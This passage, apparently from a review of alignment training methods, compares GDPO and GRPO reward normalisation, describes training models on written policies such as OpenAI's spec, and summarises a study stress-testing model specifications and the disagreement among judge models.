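| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.756 | 5.760 | 5.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.425 | 5.600 | 5.703 |

GDPO has almost no advantage over GRPO on the Llama model. On a tool-calling test with a larger Llama model, GDPO scored lower than GRPO with two rewards (55.4% against 57.1%) but higher with three. The researchers who reported this test were promoting a rival method, as Wang and colleagues were, so the comparison isn't neutral. The strict version of their method drops answers that score above average on one reward and below average on the other, so it doesn't train on the cases where the two values conflict. For example, the model never gets a direct penalty for an answer that is very useful but dangerous.

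*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the more general point that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide based on one team's training logs, reports four failed attempts with separate normalisation and recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness. These failures are weak evidence against GDPO, because one attempt ran out of memory and the team's method, which has a slightly different name, may differ from Liu and colleagues' version. But the recommendation agrees with Liu and colleagues' own result on length.

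### Written priorities

Developers also write documents, known as constitutions or model specifications, that describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, through both general principles and more specific rules. A written rule can depend on context in ways that would be awkward to build into a formula. For example, the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe lets the model give a broad overview of how car thieves work. But if the user says they want to commit a violent act, the model should refuse to give even general information it could otherwise share.

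To teach a model written priorities, Yuan and colleagues first add the relevant policy to a prompt and tell the model to consult it before answering. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and a second model that can see the policy filters out unsafe answers. They then train the model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the original prompts, without the policy text. In the reinforcement learning stage, they also use the policy as the standard for the safety score s.

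Updating the policy was also a decision about values. Under the old version, the model had to refuse if the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing. The new test is whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. That decision determines what s measures, so no formula for combining h and s could make it. OpenAI keeps the detailed policy internal, so outsiders can't easily check whether the graders apply it well.

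### Testing what models do when values conflict

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how well model specs settle conflicts between values. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

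Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. For each value, another model rated every response from 0, strongly against the value, to 6, strongly in favour. Out of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced strong disagreement across most of the models.

Models from different companies have different instructions, so disagreement between them isn't necessarily a fault. The more informative test used five OpenAI models that share one published specification. Three language models judged whether each response complied with it. All five models failed in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different responses all break the rules, the rules may conflict. For example, under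 the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also restrict dangerous information. When a request for such information might be legitimate research, a model can break the second rule by answering or the first by refusing.

In other cases, the specification was too loose. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, but the judges counted all of these responses as compliant. A reward like Yuan and colleagues' would score the responses that suggested alternatives higher, because it gives credit for indirect help.

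The judge models often gave different verdicts too. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses as problematic, compared to 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their overall agreement was 0.42 by Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The response left out both topics but said nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated this as a breach of factual accuracy, and o3 did not.

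The percentages don't show how often such conflicts come up in ordinary use, because language models wrote the scenarios specifically to create conflicts. Language models also did the judging, and some cases where all five models failed may reflect poor training or a judge's mistake instead of a contradiction in the text. The 12 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

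The disagreement between judges matters for training as well as for testing, because similar models supply the scores that other models learn from. When the reward is the product h × s, a helpful answer earns h if the judge gives it s = 1 and zero if the judge gives it s = 0.
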